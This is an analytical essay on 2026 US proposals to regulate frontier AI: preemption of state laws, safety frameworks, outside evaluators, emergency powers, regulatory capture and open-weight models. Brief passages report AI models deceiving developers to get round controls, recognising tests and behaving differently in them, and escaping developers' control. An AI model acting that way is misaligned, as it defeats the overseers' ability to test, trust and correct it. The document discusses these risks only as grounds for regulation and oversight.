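Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft on June 4, 2026. The draft was 269 pages long, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), and much of it dealt with jobs, education and research. In an article quoted by DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the two sponsors argued that AI policy would last only if both parties wrote it.

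The frontier rules in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of these rules apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue the year before. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. Every six months, a private organisation licensed by CAISI must check whether they comply and whether their safeguards are good enough, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in specified ways such as helping to develop a biological weapon.

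The preemption clause is much broader than these duties. No state could enforce a law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model", even for models far too small for the federal rules to cover. But states could still regulate a model's deployment and what happens afterwards, including how companies distribute and offer it.

The hypothetical state rule could fall under either of those two provisions. The state would say that its rule governs release, the developer would say that testing a model before release is part of development, and either could win. A sponsor who wanted certainty for companies would need to define the line between development and release more clearly.

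Preemption would end three years after enactment unless Congress renewed it. The federal duties would end at the same time, along with the draft's legal basis for CAISI. Developers would have up to a year to publish their frameworks, so the main duty might be enforceable for only about two years.

### The FRONTIER Act as introduced

On July 23, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the frontier rules as a separate bill, H.R. 9925. The six sponsors were three Republicans and three Democrats, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) differs from the June draft on nearly every important point.

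| | Great American AI Act draft (June) | FRONTIER Act as introduced (July) |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to publish a framework | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with over $500 million in revenue the previous year | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Outside checks | Compliance and adequacy, every six months | Compliance, every year; for developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, also adequacy, at least every six months |
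| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Reports to law enforcement if lives are at imminent risk | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation per day | The same, but $10 million for defying an emergency order |
| Emergency power to halt a model | None | Commerce secretary |
| State laws displaced | Laws specifically regulating the development of any AI model | New duties on developers about catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside checks and incident reports |
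| Length of preemption | Three years | No end date |

The bill gives most of the oversight to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Within 180 days, this official would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, which California's law leaves largely to the companies. States could no longer write their own rules on these subjects, but their attorneys general could choose to receive the developers' reports and could sue under the federal act. A federal suit over the same violation would put a state's suit on hold.

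A licensed assessor who found a company's safeguards inadequate would recommend changes. The company would have to describe how it was responding, and the assessor would report whether the response was enough. The bill does not expressly require the company to follow the recommendations. If the danger was imminent, the assessor would have to refer the case to the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

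The secretary could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final one 90 days, renewable on a new finding of imminent danger. Anyone who wilfully broke an order could face ten years in prison. No other federal official, including the president, could use any other process to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That might have ruled out the export controls on Mythos and Fable in June 2026, depending on the government's reasons for them.

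This power is stronger than anything in OpenAI's blueprint, but it applies only in emergencies. A model that failed a biological test without posing a "present or impending" danger could stay on the market.

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says that the act's preemption clause covers only the subjects the act regulates, and names the California, New York and Illinois laws as its targets. But the clause's text bars states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in the three areas it lists. A California lawyer could argue that SB 53's duties are not new, because they were in force before the federal act. The summary suggests that the sponsors meant to preempt those duties too, but the summary isn't law.

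The clause would clearly preempt the hypothetical state rule, because it covers any requirement to get outside approval as a condition of release. If the state let the developer run the test itself and only forbade the release of a model that failed, the clause would probably not cover the rule. But the state would have trouble enforcing that rule, since it could not require the company to disclose the results, and the company could still argue implied preemption.

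Some developers could end up with weaker rules than before. The clause protects every AI developer, but the duty to publish a framework starts at $1 billion in AI spending. A company that had spent $900 million would not have to publish a framework under federal law, and no state could require one. The under secretary could raise the coverage thresholds but not lower them, so if dangerous models became cheaper to train, more of their developers would fall outside the federal duty until Congress changed the act.

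The largest companies could temporarily have no duty to publish a safety framework. The act would give them up to a year to publish their federal frameworks, but its preemption clause would take effect as soon as the president signed it. If the clause does displace SB 53, California would lose its framework rule that day. Congress could fix this by adding one sentence that delays preemption until the federal duties apply.

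### The White House and Cato

President Trump's executive order of December 2025 targeted state AI laws without waiting for Congress. It gave the attorney general 30 days to set up a task force that could challenge these laws, for instance as unconstitutional burdens on interstate commerce. The Commerce Department had 90 days to identify the most burdensome ones, and states that had them could lose some federal broadband money. The order also told officials to draft a preemptive federal statute that would leave in place state laws on some subjects, including child safety and the state's own use of AI.

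An executive order cannot preempt state law by itself. The government has to win in court, and the pork decision makes its interstate commerce argument difficult when a state law treats local and out-of-state companies alike. Even a complete victory would remove state rules without creating a federal one. At the time of the September accord, the administration still offered no binding replacement.

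Londono (2026), in Cato's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, thinks that the threat of a veto could produce a limited law that deals with the main concerns without holding back innovation. Preempting state laws would be an obvious part of a deal, because it would give Trump something in return for signing new duties into law. Democrats would have to decide how much federal safety regulation to require in exchange. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the midterms but thinks the elections could lead to a federal standard.

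### The Senate vote of 2025

Opponents of preemption often cite the Senate's 99–1 vote on July 1, 2025, to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The version the House passed would have barred enforcement of most of these laws for ten years, and the Senate version tied a moratorium to federal broadband money. Several Republican governors had also opposed the moratorium.

Opposition to the moratorium was weaker than the count suggests. By the time of the vote the moratorium had clearly lost, and even its leading supporter, Ted Cruz, voted to remove it. The moratorium also offered nothing in place of the state laws, whereas the FRONTIER Act would create federal duties and an emergency power. The vote is good evidence that the Senate would not preempt state laws without federal rules to replace them, but it doesn't show how much federal regulation would be enough to change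 senators' minds.

### What differing state rules cost

The claim that state laws are expensive to follow is plausible but poorly documented. OpenAI gives no cost figure in its blueprint or in either of Lehane's statements. It also somewhat weakens the claim by describing the California, New York and Illinois laws as a consensus with common requirements. If that is right, a company can write one framework and adapt it slightly for each state. Different deadlines are also manageable, since a company that owes one report in 72 hours and another in 15 days can prepare both within 72 hours.

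Lehane worries especially about startups, but lawmakers have mostly aimed frontier rules at large companies. A developer that just met the FRONTIER Act's spending test would spend about $330 million a year on AI. If following several state laws cost it $10 million a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, that would be 3 percent of its AI spending. For a developer at the $10 billion mark, it would be 0.3 percent. Such costs would be noticeable but would hardly decide who leads in AI.

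The cost argument gets much stronger if states start requiring their own tests. A proper trial of whether a model helps novices in a laboratory needs participants, supervision and weeks of work. If ten states each demanded a different trial before release, a developer could spend months repeating nearly the same experiment, and the states would learn little from it. A federal ceiling on such tests would save a good deal of effort. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from requiring outside laboratories to run them, but might still let each state require developers to run a different test themselves. Yet it would preempt state rules on disclosure and incident reporting, where differences are relatively easy to manage.

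### The risk of a weak ceiling

If Congress replaced state laws with a weak federal standard, no state could make up for it, and companies happy with the result would have every reason to resist a stronger one. Critics thought the June draft was too weak. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. A House Democratic commission on AI also found it inadequate, according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026). Industry and labour groups opposed the draft too, as the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) noted, so not everyone who disliked it wanted it to be stricter.

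Under the FRONTIER Act, the strength of the federal standard would depend largely on who held office. The under secretary would review the minimum requirements every year and could tighten them without a new law, which would help the standard keep up with the technology. But an under secretary who disliked regulation could write weak requirements, and California could not respond with stricter ones of its own. The states' present laws are modest, so they would lose little at first. They would lose more if a new danger appeared and Washington did nothing, because they could not act themselves. OpenAI's own method of reverse federalism needs states that can try rules first, and a permanent federal ceiling would end those experiments in frontier safety.

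An end date reduces this risk. The June draft would have let states regulate again after three years unless Congress renewed the arrangement. The FRONTIER Act as introduced had no such provision. Its sponsors revised it in November 2026, and by December all the main bills before Congress allowed stronger state laws to stand.

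## The case for government-set rules that states may exceed

A federal floor would set one national minimum standard and let California or any other state require more. Its supporters accept much of the argument for national rules, but they want public officials to decide how safe a frontier model has to be, and they doubt that Congress will set the right level the first time. By late 2026, supporters included consumer groups, members of Congress from both parties and, with conditions, Anthropic.

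The case for government-set rules usually begins with the conflict of interest in company-written ones. Under California's SB 53, a developer picks the danger level and the state enforces it. Suppose a new model gives novices real help in making a known pathogen. The company's own employees decide whether that help counts as "significant", and the company may lose months of sales if they decide it does. Even honest employees can lean towards the answer that lets the launch go ahead.

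On September 16, 2026, twenty organisations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's leaders asking that government "set mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards" for advanced AI. Their letter, published by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), also calls for compulsory independent audits and a strong federal floor. The signatories accuse companies of not fully disclosing accidents in which the companies lost control of unreleased models, though the letter gives no details of particular cases.

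Disclosure also can't keep a model off the market. A carmaker that publishes bad crash results loses buyers, but most of the people a pathogen would kill are not the developer's customers. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explains why the company had once settled for disclosure. In 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take or how best to test for them, so a detailed law might have imposed pointless duties and missed the real risks. Published tests and incident reports would provide evidence for better-aimed rules later. Amodei thinks the hacking abilities of Mythos now provide that evidence.

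The case for letting states exceed federal rules rests mostly on how easily mistakes can be corrected. If a federal floor is too low, a state can add stricter requirements, but only Congress can raise a federal ceiling. The drawback of a floor is that one state's badly designed requirement can burden the whole country. Supporters accept that risk because they consider weak rules more likely, and more dangerous, than excessive ones.

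This view has conservative support too. The Institute for Family Studies signed the September letter, and the Washington Examiner reported that Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter" when the June draft came out. At least one signatory accepts some preemption, however. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the advocacy group Public Knowledge backed July's FRONTIER Act once its preemption clause covered only catastrophic risks.

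### Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework

Anthropic (2026) published the most detailed company proposal of this kind in June. Its *Advanced AI Framework* would cover a developer that trains models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Its computing threshold is a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's, but its company test is harder to meet. A developer with $100 million in revenue and $400 million in annual AI spending could be covered by the FRONTIER Act but not by Anthropic's rules. Anthropic concedes that dangerous models may become cheaper to train and suggests that a test of capabilities might eventually be better.

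The duties cover four risks: biological weapons, offensive hacking, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The June executive order is much narrower, focusing on hacking.

Every covered developer would publish and follow a safety framework, name the corporate officer responsible for it, and certify each year that the company had complied. It would publish test results whenever it released a significantly more capable model, or one with materially weaker safeguards than a comparable earlier model. It would report serious incidents to a government agency within 15 days. These include the theft of model weights and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to get round controls.

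At least every six months, the developer would also publish a risk report covering all the models it offers to customers and any substantially riskier ones it uses only internally. The report would estimate how much of each of the four risks remains after safeguards. The developer could remove trade secrets and security details, but a reader of the public version should be able to reach roughly the same conclusion as a reader of the full version. Companies would probably argue about this demanding requirement more than about any other part of the report.

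Within six months of the law's enactment, each developer would have to engage at least one independent evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would see the unredacted report, get access to the company's most capable models and question its staff. It would then publish a review, including any disagreement with the company about the level of risk. Anthropic recognises that companies might seek out the most lenient evaluator. It suggests that the government could rate evaluators and randomly assign highly rated ones in high-stakes cases.

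**Grounds for action.** Anthropic is less definite about how the government should stop a dangerous model, and offers a range of options. Under the main one, an agency could act if it found that:

- a required report or evaluation was missing or unpublished;
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest;
- the evaluator had too little time or access;
- the company's own assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe from the models as deployed, even with safeguards working.

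The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further covered models until the company fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. To prevent abuse, legislators could make the agency go to court for any of these. They could also bar it from relying on its own assessment of the risk, require it to treat equally capable models alike, and give companies a fast appeal.

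These protections make the evaluator very important. If the agency may not act on its own view of the danger, and the company and its evaluator both conclude that a model is safe, the agency can intervene only by showing that a report was missing or the evaluation was badly done. It could not intervene if the evaluation was competent but reached the wrong conclusion.

The timing of reviews is also looser than the case against mere disclosure would suggest. Evaluators would review a developer's models regularly, but the framework does not clearly require an outside review before each release. The fourth ground, which concerns models "as deployed", might therefore not apply until a dangerous model was already on sale.

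The penalties are better designed than those in the July FRONTIER Act because they would rise with repeated violations and with a company's worldwide revenue. The July act has a fixed maximum of $1 million per violation per day for most breaches, so one violation lasting a year could cost $365 million. That is about 7 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $5 billion but less than 1 percent for one that takes in $50 billion.

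### Amodei's comparison with aircraft certification

In his essay, Amodei goes further than the framework and proposes mandatory outside testing of models above a computing threshold. He compares the system to aircraft certification by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A model that fell short of high safety standards would stay off the market, and the government could reverse a release already made. Either a government agency or private organisations inspected by the government could do the testing.

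Part of this comparison is sound. A manufacturer can't sell an airliner just because it has published a safety policy, and the FAA can ground an aircraft type that turns out to be dangerous.

The FAA tests an aircraft type against failures that engineers already understand. A wing, for instance, must go three seconds without breaking under one and a half times the greatest load expected in service. Nobody has a comparable list of the ways a frontier model can go wrong. After release, users find new ways round its refusals or connect it to tools that the testers never tried. Unlike a wing, a model may also recognise a test and behave differently in it, so a pass is much weaker evidence of safety.

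Aviation has also had trouble with unfamiliar failures. Boeing gave its 737 MAX a new flight-control system and underestimated the effects of a malfunction. The FAA had left much of the certification work to Boeing's employees, and two crashes killed 346 people before the agency grounded the aircraft. The crashes show the risk of letting a developer's chosen evaluators do the testing. They also show the value of a power to withdraw approval, which may matter more for AI than the certificate.

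Amodei calls aircraft the best analogy for AI only at the present stage. He argues that governments may need stricter measures if the most powerful systems come to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials".

### Anthropic's draft bill of October

Within four months Anthropic had turned its framework into a draft bill that many of its usual allies disliked. Politico obtained the confidential text and published a report about it on October 16. Anthropic confirmed the draft and described it as a version of the June proposals, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

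The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and the companies could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.

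In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judges the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The draft would let evaluators certify themselves, with no government standards to meet. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicts that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. To stop a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. The court would also have to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model on the market.

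The draft would also preempt the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws. In June, Anthropic wrote that Congress should preempt state laws only if the federal rules at least matched the strongest measures in its framework. The June document mentioned licences, ratings and random assignment for evaluators, so a law with self-certified evaluators seems unlikely to meet that condition.

Hashim does say the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and automated AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

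### The November proposals

On November 19, Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act, one of two proposals that came out in the House that day. The announcement from Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), lists safety frameworks, incident reports and greater transparency among the duties. The bill would add civil penalties and a "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Jacobs described it as "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy welcomed the outside check on companies' work and the room for Utah to set its own safeguards. The sponsors were still asking experts for comments on the text.

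Representative Lori Trahan published a section-by-section summary of a revised FRONTIER Act the same day, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The revision would let states go further than the federal rules, which removes the main objection that supporters of a floor had to the July version. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, ARI also objected that the July bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. Anthropic's June framework would have required anonymous internal channels and banned retaliation against employees who went to the government.

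In the Senate, Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, has put forward her own framework, and one bill would require government approval before a model is released. Under an approval rule, a model stays off the market until officials act, so an understaffed agency would delay safe models. If officials instead had only the power to block a model, it would go on sale unless they acted, and an understaffed agency would let dangerous models through.

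A federal law can grant strong powers without letting states set stricter rules. The September Senate draft that would override state laws would give the federal government power to block models and also impose a duty of care, as Stan reported. This is a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions, and it can apply even to dangers that no rule mentions.

Who chooses the evaluator is as contentious as who may stop a model. Under Anthropic's framework, developers would normally choose their own, subject to any licensing or ratings the government introduced. The July FRONTIER Act required evaluators to have a government licence. It also told the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on whether evaluators were independent of the AI industry, according to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.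 The September letter insists on independent evaluators but doesn't propose who should appoint them. Random assignment seems the best protection, because an evaluator that gets work whatever it concludes has little reason to please the company.

### One model, from adverse finding to court

Suppose a developer rates a model's risk as low and releases it, and an evaluator soon finds that the model gives novices real help with a known pathogen even with its safeguards on. What happens next depends heavily on which proposal is law.

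Under Anthropic's June framework, with all its suggested protections, the evaluator publishes its disagreement, leaving out anything a weapon-maker could use. The agency reads the review and checks that the evaluator was qualified and had enough access. It doesn't have to prove the danger itself, because the evaluator's finding is one of the listed grounds. It sues for a corrective order, which requires a company to fix a stated problem and sets a penalty for failing to. The developer might have to limit the model's biological answers to vetted researchers, have the evaluator test the model again, and release no other covered model in the meantime.

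If the danger is imminent, the agency can get a provisional order that takes effect at once and lapses after a set period unless the court upholds it. The developer can argue that the evaluator made a mistake or that the agency ignored a rival's equally capable model. If the court agrees with the agency, the restrictions stay in place until a new test shows that the safeguards work.

Under Anthropic's October draft, the evaluator must notify the Commerce Department of a risk within 72 hours of finishing its assessment, but only if the risk is imminent. The department must then make its own detailed case in court. A developer could reply that the danger is real but not imminent, because nobody is known to be planning an attack. If the judge agreed, the model would stay on sale.

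The July FRONTIER Act lets the commerce secretary suspend a model for up to 45 days, without first going to a judge, if the danger is imminent. If a model is dangerous but the danger is not imminent, the act provides only for the evaluator's recommendations and no corrective order.

If a court has to rule before a model is suspended, the public lives with the risk while it deliberates, but if the secretary can act first, the developer may lose sales on a model that turns out to be safe. To use invented figures, a company that earned $25 billion a year from the model would lose about $3 billion in a 45-day suspension. If a pandemic would cost $1 trillion, the suspension would be worth the lost sales if it lowered the chance of one by about 0.3 percentage points. With stakes this uneven, it makes sense for the secretary to act first, with a prompt hearing afterwards.

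### Political misuse, slow agencies and too few staff

A government can use the power to stop models to punish a company it dislikes. Anthropic has reason to worry about this, because the administration used export controls against two of the company's models in June. Hashim sees the October draft as the work of a company focused on protecting itself from a "capricious executive branch".

But the June episode also weakens the objection, because the government restricted those models without any frontier AI statute. LawAI argues that the episode showed the need to deal with such risks in a transparent and legally sound way. A statute can list the grounds for action, require equal treatment and let a company appeal quickly. It can also bar the government from restricting models by other means, as the July FRONTIER Act tried to do for imminent catastrophic risks. Officials could still abuse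 the power, but they would have to explain their decisions to a judge. However, an agency confined to the listed grounds may be unable to act on a danger the statute doesn't cover.

A more practical worry is that agencies may act slowly. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the July bill created the under secretary's office in a single line of its definitions. That office would have had to write the minimum requirements for safety frameworks, license and supervise evaluators, and define what counts as a substantial change to a model. Amodei admits that Congress can take several years to act, and that AI may change completely in that time.

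With a floor, state laws keep applying if the federal office is late, which avoids the gap in developers' duties that the July bill could have opened. Congress could also write the simplest duties, such as publishing test results, directly into the statute so that companies wouldn't have to wait for the agency.

The government is also short of people who can do this work. CAISI had an appropriation of $15 million, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026). The June draft would have raised this to $100 million a year and let CAISI pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale allows. Even the larger sum is only a tenth of the annual AI research spending at which a single company would meet Anthropic's spending test. Private evaluators would do some of the work, but Anthropic concedes that a mature independent evaluation industry doesn't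 yet exist, and the evaluators would compete with the government and the developers for the same experts. A common fund, paid for by the industry and controlled by the government, would help with money and independence, but it wouldn't quickly increase the number of experts. An early deadline for universal evaluation might therefore lead to many shallow reviews, so it would be better to start with the few most capable models.

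### Anthropic's interest in binding rules

Critics may suspect that Anthropic wants rules its rivals can't meet, and it does have an obvious interest in such rules. Its policy already requires a Risk Report every three to six months, so a legal duty to publish one every six months would add less work for Anthropic than for a competitor starting from nothing. The framework exempts companies below its revenue and spending thresholds, which protects most startups, but a large rival with a small safety team would have to catch up.

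The October draft suggests a different worry, that Anthropic's interests led it to make the rules more lenient. Given the chance to write the law, Anthropic chose self-certified evaluators and a heavy burden of proof for the government. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI whom Hashim quotes, concluded that Anthropic feared rules enforced against itself more than it feared the government's inability to enforce them against everyone. The draft is a good reason not to let any developer write the statute, and it supports the main point of the floor's advocates. Many of the June proposals match what consumer and safety groups with no models to sell are asking for, so legislators can judge them on their merits.

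### Prospects in the Congress of 2027

Any bill not enacted before the new Congress sits on January 3, 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. The FRONTIER Act shows how slowly even a popular proposal can move. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that in August Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, was pushing for a committee to take up the bill in September and add rules on containing models during tests. In late November Trahan still had not published the revised text.

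The change of majority helps supporters of a floor. Jacobs, Beyer and Trahan will belong to the party that controls the House's agenda, and Cantwell is in line to take over the Senate Commerce Committee from Ted Cruz, the leading supporter of the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws. Because the two bills now agree on state law, House Democrats can concentrate on powers and evaluators. Maloy's sponsorship also gives Republicans who care about states' rights a bill they can support.

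But a floor leaves stricter state laws in force, which gives up the concession that might have persuaded President Trump to sign. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so Democrats will almost certainly need Republican help. Developers will also have less reason to lobby for a federal law that doesn't relieve them of state ones. A likely compromise is a ceiling only on the work that would be most wasteful for states to duplicate, such as laboratory trials of biological risk, with a floor for everything else. Anthropic's June framework would allow something close to this if the federal rules were strong enough, but the September letter's signatories would probably resist it unless the federal test came with a power to stop models that failed.

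## The case against a single binding standard now

Some people oppose a binding federal safety standard for frontier models for now, whatever Congress decides about state law. They include free-market groups, developers who let anyone download their models, and executives whose companies compete with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Most of their arguments concern what happens when a few large companies and one agency define safety for everyone else, and do not depend on AI being safe.

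### The executives who lobbied against a new body

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta advised President Trump against the industry-run body Demis Hassabis had proposed. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk also took their concerns to Trump in the late summer of 2026, though Musk had called the proposal thoughtful in July. According to *젠슨황·머스크, AI 빅3 주도 '민간 감독 기구' 설립 무산시켜* (정, 2026), a Korean account of a Wall Street Journal report, their main concern was that the body could concentrate influence in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They preferred to keep the existing rules. Zuckerberg has also argued that AI companies already have enough responsibility and incentive to build safe technology.

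Zuckerberg also warned Trump that losing "even a month" could put the American lead over China at risk, according to Tech Times UK's *Zuckerberg Privately Warned Trump on AI Regulation* (2026). The lead is short enough for a month to matter. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that it had shrunk from 12–18 months to 4–6 months, as Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) reports.

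But Meserole blamed part of the change on distillation, in which one developer trains a model on the outputs of another's. A White House official said the Chinese company Moonshot AI had built its Kimi K3 model partly by distilling Anthropic's Fable. Developers cannot distil a model they cannot access, so a rule that delays release but not internal work might lengthen the American lead. Zuckerberg's warning is more persuasive against rules that delay training.

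These executives have their own interests. Nvidia sells more chips when everyone builds faster, and Meta and Musk's xAI would have to follow rules largely written by rivals. Zuckerberg did not object to every commitment, however. Gold (*How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, 2026) traces the September accord to Zuckerberg's thinking during a state dinner the week before. Stan (*‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, 2026) adds that Zuckerberg drafted the document and that Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign. The accord lets each company write its own internal standards, which is what an opponent of a common standard would want.

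### Compliance costs and regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. It can happen without bribery, because companies hold most of the information a regulator needs, hire its former staff, and care far more about a particular rule than members of the public do. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, while startups and open-source developers would find it much harder.

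Suppose a rule costs every developer $20 million a year, mostly for laboratory trials and audits that cost the same however many customers a model has. These figures are invented:

| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $20 billion | $40 million |
| Annual compliance cost | $20 million | $20 million |
| Cost as a share of revenue | 0.1 percent | 50 percent |

A large developer can even profit from the rule. If five small developers close because of it, they leave behind $200 million in sales. If the large developer picks up half of those sales and keeps 50 cents of each dollar as profit, it gains $50 million, or $30 million after paying its own compliance cost. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. It gives the large developer a reason to support an expensive rule whether or not the rule makes anyone safer.

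There is some evidence that regulation can entrench incumbents. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) studied websites after the EU's privacy law took effect in 2018. The sites cut the number of outside technology suppliers they used by about 15 percent, and suppliers owned by Google and Facebook gained market share, although the overall change had faded by the end of the year. Government agencies have protected incumbents more directly. Between 1950 and 1974, the US Civil Aeronautics Board received 79 applications from companies that wanted to start scheduled airlines and approved none.

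The usual reply is to exempt small developers. Under the July FRONTIER Act, none of the five small developers would have been large enough to need a safety framework. An exemption answers most of the objection about cost. It creates a smaller problem, because a growing company could avoid $20 million a year in costs by keeping its AI spending just below the threshold, but legislators can phase the duties in.

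An exemption does less to prevent capture, because the large companies could still push for rules that suit them, such as duties they already perform. Supporters of common rules therefore want public representatives and open-source developers on the board of any standards body. These members would need their own technical staff and access to test results, or they would have to take the companies' word on most questions.

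Business groups also object when legislators impose requirements before the relevant standards exist. Tomkowitz (2026), in *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, testified for the US Chamber of Commerce against a set of New York City bills, some of which would require companies to meet standards that had not been written. The Chamber wants clear, public standards before enforcement begins. The same objection applies to the July FRONTIER Act, under which an official would have set the minimum content of safety frameworks after the law passed. This matters more for frontier AI than for most products because the science of testing is still immature. The trade group NetChoice also worries about audits. Its policy director, Patrick Hedger, told the Washington Examiner that the June House draft could put entrepreneurs' trade secrets at risk.

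### Open-weight models

An open-weight developer publishes its model's weights, so anyone can download the model, change it and run it on their own computers. Rules written for hosted models, which customers reach through the developer's servers, can be impossible for an open-weight developer to follow.

Suppose an evaluator discovers, a month after release, that a model gives novices real help in making a pathogen. The developer of a hosted model can block those answers for every user the same day. An open-weight developer can publish a safer version, but thousands of people may already have the old one. Just Security explains that the filters on a hosted model do not apply to a downloaded copy, and that users can cheaply train away its refusals. A law that required developers to monitor users, restrict access or withdraw a dangerous model would therefore effectively ban open release, perhaps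 unintentionally.

That ban would have drawbacks. Outside researchers study open-weight models in ways that hosted models do not allow, and businesses use them to avoid depending on a few suppliers. Control over a model's safeguards can also help users in an emergency. According to a headline in Kahn's newsletter, Hugging Face resorted to a Chinese model to fight off an autonomous cyberattack because the guardrails on American models had hindered its defence.

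An American ban might not keep dangerous abilities out of reach for long. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in mid-2026 that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking skill. Defenders can use those months to fix vulnerabilities. But a rule that binds only Americans would mostly delay the spread of these abilities, and the burden would fall on the American open-weight developers who obeyed it.

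But this objection is also the best argument for testing before release. If nobody can recall a model, the last chance to find out that it is dangerous is before anyone downloads it. A fair rule for open weights would require testing the model with its refusals trained away, as an attacker could do, and would drop the later duties that its developer cannot perform. Some models would fail that test even though a hosted version with good filters could pass. Developers could not release the weights of those models, but they would at least have a rule they could follow.

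### Competition among standards

As long as companies use different tests, they can learn from conflicting results. Suppose one developer tests for biological risk with written questions, and another has novices attempt laboratory work with the model's help. If a model does badly on the questions but doubles the novices' success rate, both developers learn that the questions miss something important. If a law had already made the written questions the standard everywhere, nobody would have had much reason to pay for the laboratory trial.

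Bank regulation shows how a mistake can spread through an industry. Under a rule that American regulators adopted in 2001, a bank needed $4 of its own capital for every $100 it lent in ordinary mortgages, but only $1.60 for every $100 of top-rated securities made from such mortgages. The lower requirement gave banks good reason to buy the securities, and when the ratings turned out to be wrong, many banks lost money at the same time.

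Yet the ratings came from competing agencies. The companies that issued the securities chose and paid the agencies, so an agency with strict methods risked losing business to a more lenient one. Investors suffered the losses but did not choose the agency. AI developers who can choose among safety standards are in the issuers' position, and the people a pathogen would kill are in the investors' position.

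Competition is also slow to reveal which safety tests work when the harm is rare. A company with a poor test for catastrophic risk may go years without an accident, and its record will look as good as that of a company with an excellent test. Competition works better for the research that goes into a standard than for deciding which standard a company has to meet. A binding rule could therefore set a date for replacing its required test if researchers find a better one.

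### Liability and insurance

A government could also let developers release what they like and make them pay for any harm their models cause. No one would have to write a test in advance, and each developer, knowing more about its model than any official, would be well placed to choose the cheapest effective precautions.

*Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity* (Hovenkamp, 2026) reports that Lina Khan, former head of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), believes existing law, the courts and the FTC can handle dangerous AI products. Hovenkamp, an antitrust scholar, replies that such enforcement comes after the harm. If it were enough by itself, it would be hard to explain why so many organisations write safety standards in advance for buildings and electrical products.

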